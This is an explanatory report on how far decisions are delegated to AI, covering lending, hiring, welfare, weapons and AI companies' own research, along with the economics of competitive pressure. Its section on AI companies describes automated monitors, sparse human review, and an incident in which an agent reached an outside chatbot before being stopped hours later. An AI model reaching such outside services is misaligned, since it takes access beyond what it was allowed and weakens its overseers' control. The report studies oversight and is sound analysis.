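# Limiting How Far Decisions Are Handed to AI: Domestic Rules, International Coordination and the Pressure of Competition

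## What does it mean to hand a decision to AI?

Delegating a decision to AI means giving an AI system the authority to make it. This goes further than asking the system for information or advice, which leaves the decision to the person who asked. Companies, public bodies and armed forces have all begun to delegate decisions to AI. Governments are arguing over which decisions people should keep, what rules would ensure that they do, and whether such rules can survive when a competitor ignores them. Organisations rarely hand over a whole decision, so it helps to start with the parts of an ordinary one.

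### A loan, step by step

Suppose that a customer asks a bank for a loan. The matter passes through up to six steps:

1. Someone sets the goal: how much risk of default the bank will accept, and at what rate of interest.
2. Someone gathers the facts about the customer's income, debts and record of repayment.
3. Someone proposes an outcome: lend, refuse, or lend less.
4. Someone with the authority to do so approves the proposal, which at that moment becomes the bank's decision.
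5. Someone carries it out, by paying the money or sending a letter of refusal.
6. If the customer objects, someone hears the appeal and can change the result.

For each step, the bank can choose whether the "someone" is a person or a machine. Engineers have thought about automation in roughly this way for 25 years. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. Their model covers acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each of these can be automated to a different degree, as *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) explains. The loan example adds the goal and the appeal, which matter a great deal to the customer, and separates proposing from approving. Organisations separated these two steps before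 computers existed. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, argued that when the people who decide do not bear the financial risk, organisations control them by having some people initiate and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them.

A bank can therefore automate most of the work of lending and leave the decision to a loan officer. Software fetches the credit record, works out what the customer can afford, drafts the letter and moves the money, while the officer only approves or refuses the loan. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes an unusually clear case, a system that assists executive coaches. On a ten-level scale of automation, the system is at the top for gathering and analysing a client's body language, which it does without the coach's help, and at the bottom for deciding and acting. It points out unusual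 gestures, and the coach interprets them and decides whether to ask another question.

Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. According to *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), automating information gathering, analysis and the final action brings more benefits, causes fewer problems and is accepted more readily than automating the decision. The underlying studies date from 2014 to 2019, before the current generation of AI systems, so they are better evidence about how people work with machines than about how well today's machines decide.

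Conversely, a bank can formally make a decision that is in effect made elsewhere. The leading example is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions. This was formally true, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

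The CJEU held that where a score plays a determining role in the granting of credit, producing the score is already a decision under the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap, because the agency could call its score mere preparation, and the bank, which formally made the decision, generally lacked the information to explain the score. The ruling depends heavily on the finding about what banks do in practice. If loan officers had regularly lent to people with poor scores, the score would presumably have counted as advice. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, noted that it was far from clear that a score counts as a decision, and that the judges relied on the German court's description to settle the point.

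The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information, and they list overload and urgency among the things that determine how much of it a subordinate holds. They had in mind human subordinates with interests of their own, but the part of their theory that concerns information also applies fairly well to software. A loan officer who has a hundred files to clear before lunch, and a software score for each whose basis she cannot examine, has formal authority but little real authority.

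Authority can therefore pass to a machine without anyone having granted it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) count it as delegation when a person adopts an AI system's recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. They concede that most existing studies measure what people say they do, or would be willing to do, so nobody yet knows how common this is. To find out where authority lies in a particular bank, an observer could count how often officers depart from the score. The count would be imperfect evidence, because an officer who studies every file and agrees with a good score leaves the same record as an officer who never opens one.

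AI agents, meaning systems that can act through software tools as well as produce text, make the steps harder to keep separate. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. With a chat system these usually stay separate, because a person has to act on the answer. An agent with the right permissions can propose a change and make it in a single step. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives routine examples, such as an agent that restarts a computing service or changes the settings of a job after reading its logs. Approval remains a separate step only if somebody designs the process to stop for it.

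### In, on and out of the loop

Legislators, military officials, technology companies and scholars often describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School, provides the standard definitions for weapons, which extend easily to other decisions.

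With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. A bank's system may recommend refusing a loan, but an officer must approve the refusal. A weapon may mark an approaching vehicle as a target, but it does not fire until it receives a command. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The bank's system issues loans and refusals automatically while an officer follows them on a screen and occasionally stops one, and the weapon fires unless its operator calls off the attack. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody supervises the individual case. The bank's customer gets an answer that no employee has seen. The weapon, as the Turkish news outlet Anews described it in November 2026, selects a target and attacks after a person has switched it on, and that person may not know which target it will strike,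 or when or where.

People still describe in advance the kind of target the weapon should look for, and they choose to switch it on. In terms of the loan example, people set the goal, but the weapon does everything from gathering facts to carrying out the decision, and the target has no chance to appeal.

These labels are less exact than they sound. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for abandoning them, points out that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. Similarly, a bank where nobody approves individual loans could describe the committee that sets the cut-off score every quarter as its human in the loop.

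DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum for what the person must contribute. Human Rights Watch had already conceded a similar point when it classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. The US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" included weapons under human supervision, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, so a rule about such systems may not mean what a reader of the loop definitions would expect. Some systems also mix the arrangements. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which The Stack reported, some systems made a range of decisions on their own and passed only critical or ambiguous ones to a person, so only some customers had a human in the loop.

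DiNapoli would replace the loop terms with meaningful human control, meaning control by a person who has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. States disagree about exactly what this requires. It is the better standard for judging whether a person really decides, but the loop terms remain useful for recording what happens when the person does nothing, a use his criticism does not address. If the officer falls ill, an in-the-loop refusal waits for her approval, while an on-the-loop refusal is sent without it.

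### What makes a delegation weighty

Few people object when a machine sorts a bank's junk mail. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how one should delegate it, including how severe a failure would be and how easily someone can undo or check the result. The five tests that matter most for limits on delegation are stakes, reversibility, speed, scale, and whether the people affected can contest the outcome.

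The most obvious difference between decisions is in their stakes. A refused mortgage can change where a family lives, and a mistaken military strike can kill people. Firms seem to take some account of this. According to The Stack's report on the 2024 survey, most AI systems in British finance were used in "low materiality" functions, where an error would do limited damage.

Both a decision and the choice to delegate it may be hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues contrast reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. Refusing a home loan falls somewhere between, because the bank can change its mind next month, but by then another buyer may have the house. To keep delegation reversible, *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, requires that staff can take any task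 back from an AI agent "without friction or stigma", on the ground that organisations under productivity pressure tend to keep delegating more. A bank that has let its experienced loan officers go can still switch off its scoring system, but it will then have nobody who knows how to assess a loan.

How much speed matters depends on how long a person needs to review the decision. A loan application can wait until tomorrow for an officer to read the file, with little harm. An incoming missile leaves only seconds, and an operator on the loop who needs ten seconds to understand the screen cannot intervene in time. Speed also makes irreversible decisions more dangerous, because the mistake is complete before anyone notices it.

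Scale changes the nature of errors as well as their number. A prejudiced loan officer harms the customers he deals with, but they can try another bank. If every bank buys the same scoring system, a customer it misjudges faces the same mistake at every bank. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno draw on earlier work on "algorithmic monoculture", which found that society can be worse off when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, even if it makes each of them more accurate. They do not think this is inevitable, because it depends, among other things, on how few companies supply the systems and how similar the outputs are.

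The last test is whether those affected can contest the outcome. As Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe, delegation to doctors or lawyers is partial, open to challenge and subject to professional liability, and much of that may disappear when the delegate is an AI system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. OQ wanted to challenge a number, but the agency would not reveal what went into it. The right to contest is especially important in lending because the customer may be the only one able to report a wrongful refusal. The bank seldom discovers these errors itself, since it sees which borrowers default but never whether the people it turned away would have paid.

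A bad result on one test can cancel good results on others, so the results can't simply be added up into a score. An appeal does little good if the action is irreversible and takes effect in a second. Lending does fairly badly on stakes and scale, and tolerably on speed. A weapon that selects its own targets can fail every test.

### Rivals, and rules between states

In practice, competitors also affect how much the bank chooses to delegate. Competitive pressure is the loss that an organisation or a state expects if it keeps people deciding while its rivals do not. A bank whose officers take two days to decide will worry about a rival that answers in a minute. Armed forces describe similar pressure. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, told a US Senate hearing that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to make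 decisions "at the speed of relevance" (quoted in DiNapoli). Four years later Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for every autonomous decision. Neither remark names a rival, but speed in war is valuable only against an opponent.

A race is a kind of competition in which each side gives up safety or control because it expects the other to do so. Two banks that undercut each other's interest rates are competing, but not racing. They would be racing if each replaced its loan officers with AI because it believed the other was about to, although both would rather have kept them. Since such beliefs may be false, a state can automate its defences in response to a programme that its rival does not have.

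Limits are harder to write for dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and military or otherwise dangerous uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water and was a poison gas in the First World War. Software that recognises a vehicle in a video can be used in a traffic camera or a missile. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects the use of autonomous weapons to extend beyond war, with police forces as well as armies using them. Banning the technology would mean losing its peaceful uses, so a limit has to apply to how people use it.

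A regime is the set of treaties, institutions, rules and practices through which states govern such a matter together. One example is the regime around the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 1980. It includes separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and conferences where members review them. The working rule that members decide by consensus matters as much as any of the convention's articles because, as Anews explains, it lets a single government block what most of the others want.

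Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Inspectors can count missile silos, but it is harder to check whether a person approved a particular strike, because the evidence lies in software and in the habits of a command post. DiNapoli cites a military analyst who describes a system that the operator can choose to run with a human in, on or out of the loop. Weak verification also raises the danger of breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the others can respond.

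The simplest limit on delegation is to reserve a decision for people. Suppose a country lets only people refuse credit. Its banks must pay for loan officers and its customers must wait, but the law binds every bank in the country, so obeying it puts none of them at a disadvantage, except against foreign lenders. Now suppose the country lets only people decide to open fire. Its legislature can't bind other countries' armies, so any delay the rule causes puts only that country at a disadvantage. Countries may be unwilling to keep such a limit when their rivals do not.

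## How far have decisions been handed over by late 2026?

Nobody can give a single figure for how much authority AI systems now hold. AI developers have published the most about it, because they use their own systems to build the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, states in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating "a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". Its figures are the best starting point. For other firms, governments and armed forces, the evidence is individual cases.

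### AI research inside the AI companies

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, brought the companies' disclosures together for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They use "handoff" for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents, and divide it into three components:

- **Work:** agents write the research code, prepare the training data and carry out similar tasks.
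- **Review:** agents check what other agents have done, both for quality and for harmful behaviour.
- **Decision-making:** agents choose what to research, and authorise steps that would do severe or lasting damage if they were wrong, such as starting a costly training run or releasing a model.

A bank, for example, could use software to draft a loan refusal letter, to check the draft, or to approve the letter in place of the loan officer. Only the third use fully delegates the decision. But an officer who sees only what the checking software passes to her may have little real authority left.

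The handoff of work has gone furthest. To measure it, Anthropic borrowed a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. AI plays no part at level 0 and gives limited help at levels 1 and 2. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction while people make the choices and put the parts together. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. At level 5 it works with no person involved.

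Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at level 3. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

"Leads" suggests more authority than the definition gives, since a person still approves the result. But a researcher who asks for a faster training program and approves what comes back has let the agents decide everything in between. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and in August they made more than a billion decisions. As Mint reports, an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. No person could have approved a billion actions one by one, so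 people are on the loop at most for these small decisions.

Review has also passed largely to machines. At Anthropic, a separate system reads records of the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Further automated review narrows these down to about 50 a week that reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from the rate of flagging that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which would mean that people in this safety review read about one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues also estimate that monitors at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review.

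These shares don't by themselves show that the review is poor. If the software reliably picks out the 50 worst transcripts, reading 50 may be enough. The shares also leave out the ordinary checking that researchers do when they approve an agent's work. But nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers perform, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps. The AI monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch.

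Human intervention can also come late even when the monitor works. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The agent was still free to act during that time, even with a person on the loop.

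*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* is inconsistent about decision-making. Its executive summary says that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions, such as safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. The body of the report calls decision-making the least advanced component, and finds that people still set the overall direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The body is more convincing, because the summary bases its claim on the 26% figure, which measures work whose results people approve.

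In one Anthropic project, however, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful thing a person did was set the direction. It is also unclear which decisions the companies intend to keep for people. In a November 2026 filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it was considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions", but did not say which. Pistillo and colleagues expect handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028, based on the companies' own forecasts and the argument that people become bottlenecks once machines do everything else. But a company could automate all of the work and still require human approval, so progress in automating work is not enough to establish when authority will be handed over.

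Nearly all these figures come from the companies themselves, which may want high numbers to impress investors or reassuring ones to keep regulators away. The main outside check so far is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over 11 weeks, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It found that people remained in control of the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

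METR mainly studied the speed of progress and addressed who held authority only in passing. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the published report. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. In September 2026, some weeks before METR's report came out, Anthropic repeated its plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. That could produce better evidence if the evaluators can publish it.

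### Firms

Elsewhere in business, much of what is known about delegation comes from lawsuits and official investigations. These describe particular systems in detail but mostly concern delegation that went wrong, so they cannot show how common delegation is. Some involve ordinary rule-based software that predates today's AI.

In hiring, the best-known dispute concerns Workday, an American company whose software screens job applications for employers. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023 after more than a hundred rejections. He says one arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday says its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case continue, reasoning that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At that stage the court had to assume that his allegations were true.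 If they are, the software decided to reject some applicants, even though employers kept formal authority over hiring.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's closures of some drivers' accounts as automated decisions. Uber had used software to detect suspected fraud by the drivers, and maintained that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. As in the SCHUFA case, the judges looked at what happened in practice as well as at who was formally in charge.

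A company can hand over approval of prices to software by changing a setting. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who can reject the recommendations. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging among other things that it encouraged landlords to use an "auto-accept" function, which put recommended rents into effect without anyone approving each one. A landlord who turns it on still sets limits, and the software sets rents within them.

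Trading firms handed the whole sequence, from reading the market to placing the order, to software long before current AI systems existed. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at Knight Capital, an American broker, caused its software to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the loss at over $460 million. Knight's staff had the authority to stop the program throughout. Before the market opened, they had received 97 automated emails pointing to an error, but nobody acted on them.

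### Public administration

Public bodies have delegated to software decisions about people who can't choose another provider. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported every two weeks. Someone who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have hidden income. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies, but under Robodebt the software raised a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

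The scheme automated the finding of facts and, in many cases, the decision. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and senior officials and ministers had chosen it, so people did set the goal. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The same wrong assumption affected all of them, which is the danger of scale described in the loan example.

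The Dutch tax authority left more to its officials. It used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk of fraud or error, and officials then examined the highest-scoring files by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model used nationality as a risk factor and that officials were not told why a file had scored highly. Officials still decided whether to stop a family's benefit, but the model's scores determined which families they investigated. That selection mattered because a family could be left without support during the investigation.

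Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft in January 2020 after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to an image from a shop's camera. The software only suggested a suspect. Officers sought the warrant and made the arrest, and they could have looked for other evidence first. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition match, though the agreement does not ban the software.

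### Armed forces

The most disputed military case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

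On either account, a person approved the strikes. If the officers are right, the system was in effect selecting the targets, because 20 seconds is too short to weigh the evidence against someone. If the army is right, the system only helped gather facts. The officers' testimony is detailed and comes from several people, but outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the approval records.

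The United States has begun to organise its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. A four-star officer will lead it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, which puts it on a level with the commands responsible for whole regions of the world. Two weeks later Hegseth said that each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

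The command is evidence of how many such weapons the Pentagon wants, but not of who approves an attack. Drone counts don't show that either. The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but a pilot who steers a drone to its target by video delegates very little to it. An army that buys thousands of drones and leaves every decision to fire with a person delegates less than one that buys a few drones that choose their own targets.

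### What nobody measures

No independent organisation publishes a regular series on how much authority AI systems hold in any of these fields. The available figures mostly measure how much work AI does. For example, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, but that ratio could double without people handing any more decisions to AI. Anthropic (2026) comes somewhat closer with an index of how people use Claude, which includes how much autonomy they give it. However, the index relies on Claude's answers to questions about anonymised transcripts, and it covers only one company's products. The transcripts also seldom show whether users checked Claude's answer before acting on it.

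*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. This indicator would measure decisions directly and allow comparison between industries. Using it would require defining "major" the same way for every company and, harder still, determining who really made each decision. A bank that always followed SCHUFA's credit score could truthfully report that its officers had signed every refusal, and would appear to have delegated nothing.

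Pistillo and colleagues propose a more detailed set of measures for AI companies, most of which would also suit a bank or a ministry.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Whether review catches mistakes | Plant flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the people |
| How quickly people respond | Time the interval from an agent's action to the flag, the review and the remedy |
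| How far agents direct the research | Rate each type of task from 0 to 5, and mark any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| What agents can do without permission | Record how much computing power they can allocate to experiments themselves |
| Which decisions are reserved | Publish a list of the decisions that only people may authorise |
| Whether people judge for themselves | Plant flawed proposals and count how many of them people override |
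| Whether the limits hold | Report every case in which an agent took a reserved decision |

The rating for each line of research would correct a weakness in Anthropic's 26% figure, because a company-wide average could stay modest even if AI led every task in one line of research, from the first idea to the final test. Measuring response times would show how well review works under a heavy load. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need almost two years to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident, although a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

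Planting flaws is the most promising of these methods, and other industries already use it. American airport security projects fake images of weapons onto baggage scanner screens to see whether staff notice them, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results the examiners already know. But people may look harder when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well they usually check. The planted mistakes also have to resemble those the machine would make, and an outsider would need the organisation's cooperation or a law requiring it. Apollo tests AI monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has some interest in such tests becoming more common.

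Even so, the method could help show whether the loan officer reviews her files, since her record of agreeing with the score looks the same whether she studies every file or opens none. The bank could put a few clearly mistaken refusals among her hundred files, hold back the refusal letters, and count how many she overturns.

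## Why does competition push organisations to delegate more than they would choose?

Even if the loan officer passes the test by reading every file and overturning every mistaken refusal the bank slips in, her bank may still replace her, because reading takes time and a rival's software answers in a minute. If the software also makes better lending decisions than she does, the bank has a good reason to delegate even without competition, which only speeds up the change. Competition pushes the bank to delegate more than it would choose only if it would have kept its loan officers had its rivals kept theirs.

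A human step delays the automated steps around it, so organisations that keep such steps may lose customers or battles to those that don't. An organisation that removes human steps also loses the staff it would need to restore them. Part of the harm from bad decisions falls on outsiders, so the organisation doesn't take it into account. These arguments rest more on theory than on measurement, although the AI companies provided some evidence in 2026.

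### The last human step

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining part comes to take most of the time. Suppose a piece of work takes people 100 hours, and a machine can do any part of it 100 times faster. If people keep 10% of the work, they need 10 hours, and the machine does the rest in 0.9 hours. The whole job takes 10.9 hours, which is about nine times faster.

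| Share left to people | Human time | Machine time | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 hours | none | 100 hours | none |
| 10% | 10 hours | 0.9 hours | 10.9 hours | about 9 times |
| 1% | 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1.99 hours | about 50 times |
| 0% | none | 1 hour | 1 hour | 100 times |

If people keep a share *h* of the work and the machine is *k* times faster than they are, the speed-up is 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*). However fast the machine becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, which is ten when people keep 10%. If machines improved from 100 to 1,000 times faster than people, an organisation that left 10% of the work to people would go from 9.2 to 9.9 times its original speed, while one with no human steps would go from 100 to 1,000 times. An organisation that keeps people in the process therefore gives up more speed each time the machines improve.

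Pistillo and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI companies and conclude that each further step towards full automation yields a larger speed-up than the one before. They cite Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so without the waiting each session would take about a fifth of the time. Review is under the same pressure. If people are slow to deal with the problems that monitors flag, a company has a reason to let AI agents shut down faulty work themselves.

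The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how much work gets done in a week, and not every organisation competes on that. A loan applicant cares about how long she waits. Cutting the human share from 100% to 10% saves her 89 hours, while removing the last 1% saves only about one hour. The bank can therefore give its customers nearly all of the benefit and still leave approval to an officer. By contrast, when an AI company's experiments build on one another, halving the length of each experiment doubles the number it can finish.

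Amdahl's law also assumes that the machine sits idle while it waits for a person. But a researcher can run several Claude sessions at once and answer each in turn, and a bank can hire more officers to prevent a backlog of files, though this costs money. The human step causes the most delay where each step depends on the result of the last and extra staff can't make the human step shorter.

### Losing to faster rivals

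The chance to work faster puts pressure on organisations to delegate only if slower ones lose out to their competitors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to those willing to cede control to AI, and might become unable to compete.

This kind of selection can increase delegation without any manager changing her mind. Suppose two banks each make half of a town's loans, and only one lets software decide. If customers prefer quick answers and the automated bank's share grows to 80%, software will decide 80% of the town's loans although neither bank has changed its practice. In reality the slower bank would probably copy its rival long before that. It might do so even if the rival's software was losing money, because lenders often discover bad loans only years later.

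Some of AI's advantages over human workers are unrelated to how well it decides. Kulveit and colleagues note that a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also pay social security contributions and at least the minimum wage for people, but not for software. A bank could therefore replace an officer with software that decides less well, because she costs more to employ. The difference in employment costs is real, but Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they say that AI operates in "a regulatory vacuum", since data protection law already applied to SCHUFA's scores.

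In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson, who directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, argues that adopting AI gives a bank an immediate advantage, so its competitors have to follow and supervisors have no choice but to go along. The pressure is greatest in a financial crisis, when banks try to survive rather than maximise profit. The first bank to act limits its losses and the last may go bankrupt, so a bank that waits for a committee to approve a sale risks failing.

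If every bank lets AI act immediately, however, the systems react to one another. When one sells, others treat the sale as a sign of trouble and sell too. Many banks buy their systems from the same few suppliers, which makes the systems more likely to act alike. Danielsson expects that crises which used to unfold over days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours, leaving the authorities almost no time to intervene. If he is right, banks could be in a race in the strict sense, where all are worse off than if they had all kept slower human decisions, but none can safely slow down alone.

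Danielsson gives no figures for how much business a slower bank loses. Speed can also be the problem, because markets reward fast decisions only when the decisions are good enough. Knight Capital would probably have lost far less from its faulty software if staff had needed to approve unusual orders.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend the argument to war. They write that governments can't remove AI from their armed forces without endangering their countries, because a modern force without AI would be outmatched. They expect people to lose authority through small choices that each look sensible because they save time or money.

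This is an assertion rather than a finding, and it doesn't justify the step from owning AI to giving it authority. An army can use AI to find targets and still leave the decision to fire with an officer. The time the officer takes to decide may determine whether an incoming missile is stopped, but it hardly matters when the target is a building whose position the army has known for a week.

The number of targets is a more likely reason than the enemy's speed for the 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described in the Lavender case. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer about 200 hours. At an hour each, it would take more than 18 working years. An army that wants to strike that many targets will find human judgement too slow even if the enemy stands still. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list maintaining meaningful human control over AI-assisted command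 among the hard problems of military strength, so they evidently don't regard it as hopeless.

### Why it is hard to go back

Delegation is hard to reverse once experienced staff have gone, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that human skills may start to disappear before the software works. If a bank expects to automate lending in five years, it has little reason to train new loan officers now, and young people have little reason to choose the job. Five years later, the bank may have too few officers to manage without the software, even if it works less well than the bank had hoped.

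Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe how this happens through staff training. Beginners become experts by doing routine work, such as simple loan files, and a company that automates this work saves money at once. The shortage of experts appears years later, when experienced loan officers retire and nobody has learned to replace them. Meanwhile, the remaining experts have an incentive to turn their knowledge into data for training AI. Catalini and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop is unstable, because the supply of people who can check the AI's work shrinks as the need for them grows.

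Hendrycks and colleagues add that dependence on AI leads to more dependence, because once AI systems set the pace of an operation, people need more AI to keep up. They compare this to dependence on a power grid, which a society could in principle shut down, but only by accepting immense losses.

A welfare office has no rivals, but if it dismisses its caseworkers, it will find it just as hard as a competing firm would to return to human decisions. Competition does make it more expensive to prepare for a return. A bank that keeps a few trained officers in reserve, in case the software fails, pays salaries that its rivals don't.

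"Irreversible", the word Hendrycks and colleagues use, is too strong for most organisations. A single bank can hire officers from its competitors, and even an industry that has stopped training people can start again, although it might take years. The danger is greater when every bank stops training officers at the same time, because each one reduces the number the others could hire and bears only part of the resulting harm.

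### Costs that fall on others

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents an economic model of a similar problem involving jobs. Suppose ten identical firms make up an industry. A worker does a task for $100 and AI does it for $80, so a firm saves $20 on every task it automates. The worker loses $100 of income but recovers $30 through benefits or a new job. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the remaining $70 loss reduces the industry's sales by $35. The ten firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only $3.50 and comes out $16.50 ahead.

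Each firm does better by automating, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each saves $20 and loses $35 per task, which leaves it $15 worse off than if none had. But a firm that holds back while the other nine automate is $31.50 worse off. All ten therefore automate, even though they know they would all earn more if none did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result is less stark when AI is much cheaper. At $30 per task, the saving of $70 would exceed the lost sales, so the firms would benefit from some automation even if they decided together. But where each further task is harder to automate than the last, a large number of competing firms would still automate about twice as much as would be best for them as a group. The excess is proportional to *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), where *ℓ* is the industry's lost sales per task and *N* is the number of firms. It is zero for a monopoly,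 which bears the whole loss itself, and grows with each additional competitor.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that an agreement among the firms could solve the problem, because each firm would gain by breaking it and none can see how much its rivals have automated. They argue that only a tax on automation would fully correct the incentive. They acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to test the model. Falling profits in industries with mass layoffs would be the sign that the model holds, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits.

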